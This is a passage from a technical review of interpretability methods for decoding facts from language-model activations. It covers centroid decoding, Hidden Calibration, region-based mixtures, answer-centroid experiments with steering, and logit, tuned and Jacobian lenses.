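The last bracket is the difference of means, and the first is the state minus the midpoint between the centroids. Anything the state and both centroids have in common cancels, including the large offset that made the plain average such a poor vector for Argentina. Centroid decoding therefore needs no mean-centring, as long as the state and the centroids share that common part. They don't when they come from different kinds of prompt.

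The logit lens uses nearly the same formula. It scores a token *t* by $h^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's output vector, taken from the unembedding, and $h$ has usually been through the model's final normalisation. Here $u_t$ replaces $S^{-1}c$, and there is no correction for size, so a long output vector can score higher than one that matches the state exactly. For example, the state (2, 0) scores 4 against an output vector of (2, 0) but 6 against (3, 4). This is appropriate at the last layer, because the model picks its tokens by the same rule. But when the logit lens is used to sort states into groups, it relies on output vectors that training never fitted to those groups.

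Cho and colleagues show how large the mismatch can be. They recorded the final states of the language model OPT-2.7B on 2,048 prompts containing restaurant reviews and plotted them in two dimensions. The boundary defined by the output vectors for "positive" and "negative" separated the positive and negative reviews poorly, and the line halfway between the two groups' centroids did better. Existing corrections to the label probabilities can shift the boundary but can tilt it only within a limited range.

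### Difference vectors need a starting point

Centroid decoding compares points, but many fact vectors are arrows. In the graph-paper example, the arrow from the Chilean average (2, 5) to the Argentine average (5, 2) was (3, −3). Suppose there is also a Peruvian average at (1, 1). If a researcher treats the arrow as a point, the nearest centroid is Peru's, at a distance of about 4.5, compared with 5.4 for Argentina's, but only because of where the origin happens to lie.

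If the arrow starts at the Chilean average, it ends exactly at the Argentine average. At half its length, it ends at (3.5, 3.5), which is equally far from both. A decoded name for a difference vector therefore means little unless the researcher also gives the starting point and the multiplier. For a mean-centred vector, the obvious starting point is the subtracted average. For a difference between two classes, it is the average of the comparison class, and for an optimised vector, it is the state to which the search added the vector. One can also subtract a common average from all the centroids and compare their directions with the vector's by cosine similarity. The multiplier then doesn't affect the comparison, but the researcher must still choose which average to subtract.

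### Where a centroid gets its name

A centroid is a list of numbers, and its label depends on how the averaged states were grouped. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Chile" to the question about Ponce. Rana labels states by the model's answers, so he would count that state towards Chile's centroid. Cho and colleagues label states by the true answers, so they would count it towards Argentina's. A match with one of Rana's centroids indicates which answer the model is likely to give. Centroids based on true answers test more directly whether the correct answer can be read from the state, but each mistake by the model makes them less distinct.

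The label can also come from another classifier. To locate parts of speech in a model's activations, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) trained a probe, then averaged the vectors of all the words the probe assigned to a category, such as nouns. The idea is that vectors that repeatedly lead to the same prediction share information specific to it. The probe's mistakes carry over to the centroid, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

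Labels can even be the tokens of the text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, define a token's centroid as its mean state at one layer, taken over every position where it occurs in a large body of text. They used the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which cover 64% to 68% of the positions in their text, and studied five models, from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. They mean-centred the centroids before comparing them.

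One method predicts how token centroids move from layer to layer. It replaces each attention head's changing weights with the head's average attention from one token to another, starts from the model's token vectors, and applies the model's own MLP layers to the results without processing any text. In GPT-2, the predicted centroids had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the measured ones through the middle layers and above 0.75 at the last layer. In Qwen-3 and Gemma-2, the similarity stayed well above 0.75 through most of the network, but the Llama models were an exception. Passing each token through the network on its own gave worse predictions at every layer.

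A token's centroid deep in the network therefore reflects the text that usually precedes the token as well as the token itself. This matters for reading facts because a centroid for the token "Argentina" represents states at positions where the word has already appeared, whereas Rana's centroid for Argentina represents states from which the model is about to write the word. A state could be close to Rana's centroid without resembling the token centroid, even though both have the same name.

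### Hidden Calibration

The most extensive comparison of nearest-centroid decoding with reading a model's output comes from text classification. Cho and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a prompt shows a few solved examples and then a new case. Normally the prediction is the label word to which the model gives the highest probability. Their method, Hidden Calibration, instead uses the last layer's state at the prompt's last token. It averages these states over 16 labelled examples per class, then gives a new case the label of the class whose average is nearest to the new case's state.

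They tested it on six models, from GPT2-XL to the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, and ten datasets. The tasks included sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews and tweets, detecting hateful tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 100. Each score is an average over the ten datasets, with four solved examples in the prompt.

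| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-2.7B | Llama 2 (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label word | 30.5 | 29.3 | 38.3 |
| Best correction of the label probabilities | 41.7 | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, all output probabilities | 37.9 | 43.5 | 51.4 |
| Centroids, all output probabilities | 36.2 | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| Centroids, final states (Hidden Calibration) | 47.4 | 54.3 | 60.0 |

Hidden Calibration's relative gain over the strongest alternative is 14%, 25% and 17% in these three models. Cho and colleagues put the average gain at about 20% overall, but the method lost on some tasks. On film reviews, OPT-2.7B scored 79.5 with Hidden Calibration and 84.0 with one of the corrections to the label probabilities. Hidden Calibration won by a wide margin at sorting questions into six types, scoring 55.9 to 75.6 across the six models, while the next-best method scored 27.5 to 56.8. On a hate-speech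 dataset in which 87% of the texts had the same label, it came first in only three of the six models.

The last two rows of the table differ only in what the researchers averaged, and they show that centroids work better on the model's states than on its output probabilities. Cho and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are less informative than the states from which the model computes them, but that may be too strong. The vocabulary has far more entries than a state has coordinates, so the full list of probabilities can preserve nearly everything in the state. But a plain distance between two such lists depends mostly on the few most probable words, so the lists can contain information about the class that has little effect on the distance. Replacing plain distance with cosine similarity made no significant difference in the two models where the researchers tried it, GPT2-XL and the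 smaller Llama 2.

For reading facts, it matters more how well centroids transfer between datasets. Four of the datasets share the labels positive, neutral and negative, so Cho and colleagues built centroids on one and used them on another, with OPT-2.7B. When centroids were built and used on the same dataset, they raised the score over the most probable label word by 39 points for restaurant reviews and 37 for laptop reviews. Swapping centroids between these two datasets reduced the gains to between 21 and 29 points. Every other swap involved financial news or tweets, and changed the score by between −4 and 10 points.

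The formula for the difference between two scores shows how this can happen. If all states from the new dataset are shifted by some vector relative to the old one, the shift adds $\text{shift}^\top S^{-1}(c_A - c_B)$ to the difference between the scores of A and B. The shift is harmless only when it has no component along the direction that separates the candidates. "Positive" in a restaurant review and "positive" in a financial report evidently differ by more than a harmless shift, so a centroid's name may not apply outside the kind of prompt that produced it. Rana's country centroids carried over much better between questions about people, towns and films, but a country is also a more uniform answer than "positive".

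### Regions found without labels

Every centroid so far required someone to group the states first. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, find the groups from the activations alone, using an older statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers. It describes activation space as many overlapping clouds of points:

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k), \qquad C_k = L_k L_k^\top + \Psi$$

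Each cloud *k* has a centroid $\mu_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$, which reflects how common the cloud is. The columns of $L_k$ are the main directions in which states vary inside the cloud, and Ψ, which is shared by all clouds, describes the remaining noise on each coordinate. Because each cloud has its own $L_k$, the method models each cloud's shape separately.

A state then belongs to the cloud most likely to have produced it, which need not be the one with the nearest centroid. For example, on a single axis, a narrow cloud might be centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a wide cloud at 10 with a standard deviation of 5. A state at 4 is closer to 0, but it lies four standard deviations from the narrow cloud's centre and only 1.2 from the wide one's. If both clouds are equally common, the state is more likely to have come from the wide one. The linear form no longer follows, because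 the term $h^\top S^{-1}h$ cancelled only while all candidates shared one *S*, so the boundaries can curve.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds, with ten directions of variation per cloud, and was trained on 100 million activations from general text. The researchers found the starting centroids with an ordinary clustering algorithm, then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, shapes and weights together to make the activations as probable as possible.

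The regions don't have names yet. To characterise them, the researchers sampled 600 and collected 25 text passages that fitted each one well. GPT-5-mini judged whether each set of passages shared a broad theme or a narrow pattern, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of graduate students. One region in Llama covered films of several genres, while another centred on the token "National". Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, whereas Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Related regions tended to lie next to each other, and a concept such as emotion spread over several of them. Argentina may therefore not have a single region, and a region that looks like "Argentina" could only collect mentions of the word.

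A centroid $\mu_k$ is a location, so Shafran and colleagues steer a state $x$ by moving it part of the way to the centroid, to $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$. The directions inside a region are offsets, so the method adds them to the state.

They compared the mixtures mainly with sparse autoencoders. On average, 75% of the autoencoder features active in a given context had no direct interpretation in terms of that context, while the regions and their internal directions were mostly interpretable. The mixtures did better than the autoencoders on tasks that require finding which part of an activation carries a given variable. The mixtures also beat desiderata-based masking, a strong method trained with labels, on five of eight tasks, and often came close to distributed alignment search, the best such method. Centroids steered the models' text better than autoencoder features in most settings,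 typically scoring twice as high on a combined measure of coherence and fit to the concept. These results are good evidence for using regions as a unit of description, but weaker evidence for decoding, since neither benchmark measures how often a region's description correctly names the fact in a new state.

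## The answer-centroid experiments in four open models

Rana ran the most direct test so far of centroid decoding on facts. The test uses 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a public database of structured data. Eight relations link the subjects of these facts to 62 possible answers, all of them countries, cities, languages or sports. The four models are Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and a member of the Qwen2.5 family. All are instruction-tuned and small by present standards, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

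### The questions

Language models recall facts about famous subjects far more reliably than about obscure ones, and questions about famous subjects alone would produce few wrong answers to study. So Rana grouped subjects by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article on them (1 to 4, 5 to 19, and 20 or more) and took about a third from each group. Every subject has a single answer in the data, a unique English name and no namesake of the same kind. Some Wikidata labels are wrong. After a manual check, Rana dropped Hindi as an answer when asking which language a person spoke, and he expects a few other errors remain.

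For every fact, each model answered a plain question and a multiple-choice version with the four options in all four rotations. It also answered 4,323 rewordings of the plain questions, for a total of 15,603 prompts. A language model wrote the rewordings, and an automatic filter removed any that mentioned a candidate answer or the matching adjective, since a phrase like "the Argentine writer" for Ponce would give the answer away. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt has one fixed reply. Rana graded the first line of each reply against a hand-made list of names for each answer.

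A test question counts only if the model's answer to it has a centroid, which excludes answers the model rarely gives and replies outside the list of 62. The scores therefore measure how well decoding works when the correct label is among the candidates, which a researcher decoding an unknown state can't be sure of.

### A jump within one layer

Rana's main measure is readability, the share of test questions for which the decoder's label matches the model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, readability rises from 32% at one layer to 71% at the next. Peak readability is between 86% and 94%, depending on the model.

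To compare models, Rana defines an onset layer, the first layer *l* at which readability *R* covers half the distance from chance to its highest value:

$$R(l) \;\ge\; R_{\text{chance}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\max} - R_{\text{chance}}\right)$$

Chance is one divided by the number of candidates of the right kind, averaged over the questions. If chance were 10% and the peak 90%, the threshold for a layer to pass would be 50%.

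The answer does not finish forming at that layer. Rana also measures tightness, the ratio of the spread between the centroids to the spread of the states around their own centroids:

$$\text{tightness} = \frac{D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{within}}}$$

Tightness keeps rising for about ten layers after the onset. Tightness and readability can differ because readability depends only on which centroid is nearest. If two centroids are 10 units apart and every state is within 4 units of its own centroid, readability is 100%. Halving the scatter to 2 units would double the tightness without changing readability.

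The jump is consistent with the extraction step that Geva and colleagues describe. Rana's measurements don't test their account, because they record where the states are but not which components moved them there.

Even the 32% before the jump is well above guessing. The decoder could score this well without the model recalling anything, because names contain clues. For example, a Spanish surname makes Argentina more likely than Japan. Rana's question-text control measures how well the decoder does from the text of the question alone, without a language model. It represents each question by the sequences of two to four characters it contains, giving more weight to rare ones. It then compresses this representation to 256 numbers, which the decoder uses in place of the model's state.

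The other control keeps the states but shuffles the answers among facts of the same kind, so Ponce might receive another person's answer. All wordings of a fact keep the same shuffled answer, and the score is an average over five shuffles. Since the shuffled answers are unrelated to the states, the decoder should do no better than guessing on new subjects. If it did better, the procedure would be leaking answers from the training half to the test half. Questions about the same subject are not independent, so Rana estimated the uncertainty of his results by resampling whole subjects, rather than single questions, 300 times.

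Reading the states through the model's vocabulary seems to detect the answer later than centroid decoding does. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, to a different set of facts. In Llama3-8B, one-token answers first appeared at about layer 20, and the first tokens of longer answers at about layer 25. The onset for Rana's centroid decoder in Llama-3.1-8B is layer 15. The gap is partly due to the tuned lens having the harder task. It has to rank the right token above nearly everything else in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, while the centroid decoder chooses among at most 24 countries. The studies also used different prompts and model versions.

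An earlier version of *The Shape of Wisdom* describes answers forming in a less orderly way. It used 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark, and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, Rana applied the output layer to the state and compared the score of the correct letter with that of its strongest rival. In 42% of the 9,000 cases, the model ended on the right letter, but that letter's lead kept changing until late in the network. The answer was both right and settled in only 19% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both versions, was steadier than the others, with 986 of its 1,848 right answers settled. The earlier version scores the letters A to D, so a model could settle on the content of an answer well before the letter. The two versions also use different questions, and either difference could explain the contrast in results.

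### Given answers and true answers

The high readability scores are for the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. When Rana grouped the training questions by their true answers instead, the scores fell to between 61% and 75%. This suggests that states at the last position cluster more by the answer the model is about to output than by the true answer.

Part of the drop comes from building the centroids from true answers, because each mistake by the model blurs them. The drop therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much the model knows, but it does show that the high scores can't be used as evidence that the states contain the truth.

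### What a centroid could represent

Rana's centroids work across relations and wordings. He used centroids built from questions about one relation, such as the country a film comes from, to read the answers to questions about another with the same kind of answer, such as citizenship. From the onset onward, questions with the same answer lie near one centroid, whatever their relation or wording. This is good evidence that the centroid for Argentina is an answer vector. It is also evidence against the idea that the centroid carries a whole association, since a vector for (Aníbal Ponce, citizen of, Argentina) would not help identify a film's country. This result was likely anyway, because each centroid is an average over many subjects.

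An answer vector could still be nothing more than a high score for the word "Argentina". To test this, Rana removed from each state everything that lies along the output vectors of the answer words. He scaled these vectors as the model's final normalisation does, found a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans them (the columns of *Q* below), and subtracted the matching part of the state:

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

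The logit lens now gives every answer word a score of zero. Suppose the output vectors for "Argentina" and "Chile" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and typical states for the two answers are (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4), which are still easy to tell apart. Similarly, a decoder with refitted whitening could still read the answers after Rana removed the output directions. As a control, he removed an equal number of random directions to measure how much readability falls just from losing dimensions.

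So the centroids pick up more than the score a word already has, but this doesn't show that they represent a fact. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model has 17 more layers in which to turn an internal code into an output score. It could store a plan to output "Argentina" in that code until the last few layers convert it, and removing the output directions would leave the plan intact.

Rana also compared models that gave different answers to the same question. If one model answers "Argentina" and another "Chile", the decoded labels follow each model's own answer. The question's text and the true answer are the same for both models, so neither can explain the difference between the labels. This is the best evidence that centroid decoding reads something the model computed. But the models also differ in the word they are about to output, so the comparison can't show whether the decoder reads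 what a model associates with Ponce or only the word it is about to output.

These tests vary the relation, the wording or the model, but none of them distinguishes the answer a model has recalled from the word it is about to produce. Asking for a country of which Ponce was *not* a citizen could do so. A state that represents the fact should then be near the centroid for Argentina, and a state that represents the planned reply should be near another country's. Asking for the answer in another language would also help, because that changes the word but not the country.

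In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) changed languages in this way to study translation rather than facts. One of their prompts had Llama 2 7B translate "book" from German to Italian, and another had it translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Up to layer 11, the model still wrote the Chinese word for lemon. Between layers 12 and 16, it wrote the Italian word for lemon, and at later layers the Italian word for book. In those middle layers, the state had evidently fixed the language of the reply but not yet its content.

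In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues took the states at the last token of the word to be translated and averaged them for one concept over prompts in several languages. When they inserted this average into a new prompt, the model translated the concept into the language that the new prompt required, and did so better than with states from a single language. The average could not have had this effect if it encoded only one particular output word. However, it came from the position of the source word, while Rana's centroids come from the end of the prompt, where a model may well have already selected a word. It is still an open question whether a centroid built from English answers would make a model write the Chinese name for Argentina.

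### Moving a state to another centroid

Rana also used the centroids to change the models' answers. For a question that a model gets wrong, he takes the difference between the centroid of the right answer and the centroid of the answer it gave, and adds it to the state:

$$h' = h + \left(c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}\right)$$

With the Chilean average at (2, 5) and the Argentine average at (5, 2), as in the earlier example, a question at (1, 5) moves to (4, 2). It keeps the same offset from the group average, so the move preserves what is specific to the question. Rana made each move once, at the last position of the prompt, and then let the model write its reply without further changes. He tried seven depths, from 20% to 90% of the way through the network.

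At 90% depth, moves towards the right centroid corrected 83% to 97% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Random moves of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. Before the jump in readability, moves towards the right centroid almost never produced the right answer.

These figures don't measure whether the model knew the right answer, because Rana supplied it. He also moved states from wrong answers towards a third option, neither the answer given nor the correct one, and states from right answers towards wrong ones. These moves also change the reply. The method can therefore make a model output "Peru" about Ponce as well as "Argentina".

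Random moves are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that matters. They test little more than whether a push of that size disrupts the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used more demanding comparisons for function vectors. In a Qwen model that turned verbs into the past tense, the task's vector produced 54% of the reference effect and a random vector of the same length produced 18%, but three vectors built from related activations produced 61% to 67%. Comparing the task's vector only with the random one would have made it look special. Rana's test is less exposed to this problem because a move counts as a success only if the model gives one particular answer. His moves towards a third answer also check that the outcome depends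 on the chosen centroid.

The more serious objection is that the successful moves are large and made close to the output, so they may write the answer into the reply without any connection to recall. At 90% depth, a move is 42% to 49% as long as the state itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, this depth is layer 29 of 32, so only three layers remain.

In reply, Rana repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B with the same 224 wrong answers, scaling every move to a fixed share of the typical state's length at its layer. He reports that whether a move works depends on its depth, not its size. This addresses the suspicion that early moves fail only because they are smaller, but not the suspicion that late moves write the answer directly, which would also make late moves work and early ones fail at any given size. The check also covers only the smallest of the four models.

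Early moves may fail because, before the onset, the averages for different answers contain little information about the answer, so the difference between them hardly points towards it. Even a well-aimed early move may not last, because attention heads in later layers still bring in information from the subject.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) reports the closest independent test of this. The study used Llama-3-8B and three models with about 3 billion parameters, on prompts that ask for facts, such as "The capital of France is", or for plurals, past tenses or opposites. Agarwal copied the whole state at the last position from one prompt into another at a chosen layer. Copying the state from a prompt about Japan into the one about France made the model answer "Tokyo" about 2% of the time in early layers and 88% to 97% of the time in late layers. Copying the state at the country's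 name instead worked 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers and 2% to 4% of the time in late ones.

This agrees with Rana's finding that interventions at the last position begin to work only late in the network. It also shows that in the earlier layers, where those interventions fail, the model already has the information at the subject, where Rana recorded no states.

In Agarwal's experiments, the last position held the relation in the middle layers, before the answer arrived. When the state from "The official language of Japan is" replaced the one in the question about France's capital, the model usually answered "French". At the best layer for each model, this happened in 79% to 86% of cases, and the model gave the donor's own answer, "Japanese", in at most 11%. The copied state had changed the relation, but later layers still took the country from the original prompt. In Llama-3-8B,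 the answer itself transferred reliably from about layer 20, some five layers after it became readable in Rana's experiments on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. An answer may thus be readable before it controls the reply, though the prompts and thresholds differ too much to treat the five-layer gap as a measurement.

One of Agarwal's controls strengthens the case against Rana's late moves. Replacing a late-layer state with one from an unrelated prompt also made the model give that prompt's answer, in 92% to 97% of cases at the peak. By then, the last position apparently determines the reply almost regardless of what the prompt asked. Replacing a whole state is a cruder intervention than shifting it by the difference between two centroids, but the result makes a high success rate at 90% depth unsurprising, whatever centroids represent.

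According to Shih and colleagues, an intervention changes the state a model computes from only if a later step uses the edited value as its meaning requires. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the position after each one. After they edited the internal value for the current position, a Qwen model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. A similar test for facts could ask for the capital of the country of which Ponce was a citizen, move an intermediate state from Chile's centroid to Argentina's, and check whether the model answers "Buenos Aires". Rana's questions have no second step, so a state that represents a country and a state that only produces its name would both pass his test.

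Rana's moves do avoid another problem that Shih and colleagues describe. Their function vectors had almost no effect when scaled to the size of changes that occur naturally in the model, and worked only when they were far larger, 77 times in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The difference between two centroids has a natural size because it is the distance between two groups of real states. Rana's moves are large compared with the state, but they take it to a region the model reaches by itself when it gives the other answer.

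### Near misses

A model that gives a wrong answer may have some knowledge of the right one or none. Rana calls the first case a near miss and the second a gap, and asks whether the centroids can distinguish them. At the onset layer, he ranks all candidates of the right kind by the distance of their centroids from the state. The right answer's median rank was 1 or 2 in near misses, depending on the model, and between 4 and 8 in gaps.

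In a model with a median rank of 1, the right answer's centroid was the nearest one in at least half of the near misses, even though the model answered those questions wrongly. Some of these cases may be errors by the decoder, which is less accurate at the onset than at its peak. In others, later layers may have moved the output away from the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines related failures, in which the right token can be decoded from the model's states but gets too little support at the output.

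Rana compared the centroid rank with the output rank and the model's confidence. The output rank orders the same candidates by the probability the model gives the first token of each name. Confidence is the average log-probability per token of the model's own reply. For each score, he calculated the chance that a randomly chosen near miss scores better than a randomly chosen gap, where guessing gives 0.5. Across the four models, this chance was 0.75 to 0.82 for the centroid rank, 0.77 to 0.82 for the output rank, and only 0.49 to 0.66 for confidence.

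The kinds of answer differ in how many near misses and candidates they have, which could have produced the result, so Rana repeated the test on countries alone. The centroid rank scored 0.74 to 0.84 and confidence scored 0.36 to 0.74, with the centroid rank again scoring higher in every model. Logistic regressions on several geometric features, such as the distance to the right centroid and the margin between the two nearest centroids, gave similar results.

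The comparison with confidence is uneven because both ranks require the researcher to know the right answer, while confidence does not. For the same reason, neither rank could warn a user that a particular reply is wrong. The centroid rank is more fairly compared with the output rank, which did equally well. In this test, the centroids provided no information that the model's output probabilities lacked, but the information was available earlier, with a third to a half of the network still to come. This is useful for studying how an error develops, but it gives no reason to think that the intermediate states hold knowledge hidden from the output.

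### How far the results extend

Sports are the main exception. Their readability jumps much less, and at 90% depth it is 63% to 90%, compared with 89% to 94% for the other kinds of answer. Countries, cities and languages have names, while sports have ordinary nouns, so a large jump may be typical only of names. But the sports questions also have at most ten possible answers and all come from one relation, and Rana could not tell which difference matters.

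The candidate list is a more serious limitation, because a centroid decoder needs many questions with the same answer. Such questions are easy to find for countries but impossible to find for most facts. Few people share a date of birth, for example, and hardly any share a biography. Rana did not test open-ended answers, long contexts or questions that need several steps of reasoning, and he used only one prompt format for each model.

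*The Shape of Wisdom* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Rana, and nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of its centroid experiments. Agarwal's work supports the timing of the interventions but doesn't use centroids. Rana has released the code, dataset and derived results, and the smallest model he tested runs on a laptop, so other researchers could check the main findings with little computing power.

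## Other ways to read a vector as words

A centroid decoder can return only the names on its candidate list, and building it requires collecting labelled states for each name. Other methods don't use a candidate list. Some take words from the model's whole vocabulary, and others have a model write a description. The methods can produce different words for the same state even when they all work correctly, because they compute different things.

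### Reading a state as the next token

The logit lens goes back to a 2020 blog post by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist. A model's output scores depend on the state after a given layer plus everything the later layers add to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as

$$\text{scores} = \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)\,W_U$$

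where $F_k$ is the update from layer *k*, norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. It needs no training and gives every token a score, but it assumes that the intermediate state already uses the coordinates of the last layer.

This assumption often fails. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Its probability for each token, averaged over many texts, should match the model's own average, but in most layers the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. The few very large dimensions that distort plain distances between centroids cause part of the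 problem, because their size varies from layer to layer.

The tuned lens adds a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output at the same position. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, on ordinary text without labels. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA-13B, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

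The training target limits what the tuned lens can reveal about a fact. In "Aníbal Ponce was a citizen of", the correct next word after "Ponce" is "was". A perfect tuned lens would return "was" there, even if the state also contained all the model's stored information about Ponce.

### The Jacobian lens

A state can affect words that the model writes much later, and the Jacobian lens takes these effects into account. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the change in one output coordinate per small change in one input coordinate. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute such tables for the path from a state at layer ℓ to the final states at the same position and all later ones, and average them:

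$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *t* is the position of the state and *t′* a position where the model produces output. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. To read a state, one multiplies it by this matrix and continues as in the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

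Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "Argentina" and (0, 1) for "Chile", and that the later layers swap the two coordinates. The logit lens scores the state (0.5, 2) directly and returns "Chile". The Jacobian lens first turns it into (2, 0.5) and returns "Argentina", which is what the model would write. If its matrix leaves every state unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In real models, the two agree closely in the last several layers and differ more in earlier layers. In roughly the first third of the network, even the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise.

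Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the top token was "orange" across a range of layers and changed to "edly", the next fragment, only near the output. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens returned "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". The tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps and show the model's eventual output instead.

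The words account for only a small part of a vector. Gurnee and colleagues built mean-centred vectors from the state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" some concept, with 100 other concepts for comparison. The best combination of 16 token directions from the lens typically captured 6% to 7% of such a vector's variance. But that small part affects what the model says. When the researchers used it to replace an item the model had chosen, such as a sport, the new item reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest of the vector, scaled to the same strength. A list of decoded words may therefore capture what a vector contributes to the model's answer but leave over 90% of the vector's variance undescribed.

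### Translating a subject into an object

All three lenses ignore the relation. Linear relation decoding builds a separate map for each one, so that the map for capitals should turn the state at "Ecuador" into the state from which the model writes "Quito". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, take the subject's state *s* at its last token and the final state *o* that produces the first token of the object, and approximate the path between them as

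$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

To find *W* and *b*, they take eight subjects whose objects they know. For each one, they run a prompt that expresses the relation, with the other seven as worked examples, and compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of the path at that subject's state. If *F* stands for the model's actual computation, then

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i}\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

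This is the usual way to approximate a curve by a straight line near a known point, averaged over eight points. The slope is too shallow because normalisation inside the model hides changes in scale, so the method multiplies it by β (2.25 for GPT-J).

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a slightly different offset, which makes the role of β easier to see:

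$$o \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_i F(s_i) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first term, the anchor, is the same for every subject, so if β is too small, the map returns much the same object for all of them. Suppose the anchor gives Lima a score of 6 and Quito 5, and that Ecuador's difference from the examples, before it is multiplied by β, adds 0.8 to Quito and nothing to Lima. Lima scores higher when β = 1, by 6 to 5.8, but Quito scores higher when β = 3, by 7.4 to 6.

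Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on 47 relations, from capitals to the colours of fruit, using only facts that the model answered correctly. They counted a prediction as faithful if the map's top token, out of the whole vocabulary, matched the model's own next token. The map was faithful for more than half of the subjects in 48% of the relations. It failed almost completely on company CEOs. GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly, but no linear method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness. The map also did badly on other relations whose objects are people or companies. Adding one fixed vector to the subject's state worked less well than the full map, so a "capital of" vector is usually not enough to get from Ecuador to Quito without the model's later layers.

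The results also depend on the layer. For the sport a person plays, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When the prompt left out the words for the relation, so that the sport came directly after the name, the map kept improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word.

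The same map can be applied to any other state, which Hernandez and colleagues call the attribute lens. They told GPT-J twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top token was correct 2% of the time, while the attribute lens returned the true object from the last mention of the subject 54% of the time. So the map can still translate the state at "England" into "London" when the model writes "Oslo". This doesn't show that London affected the reply, since the researchers supplied the relation through the map.

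### What later tests found about relation maps

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test in OLMo-3-7B and found the same unevenness. The map agreed with the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

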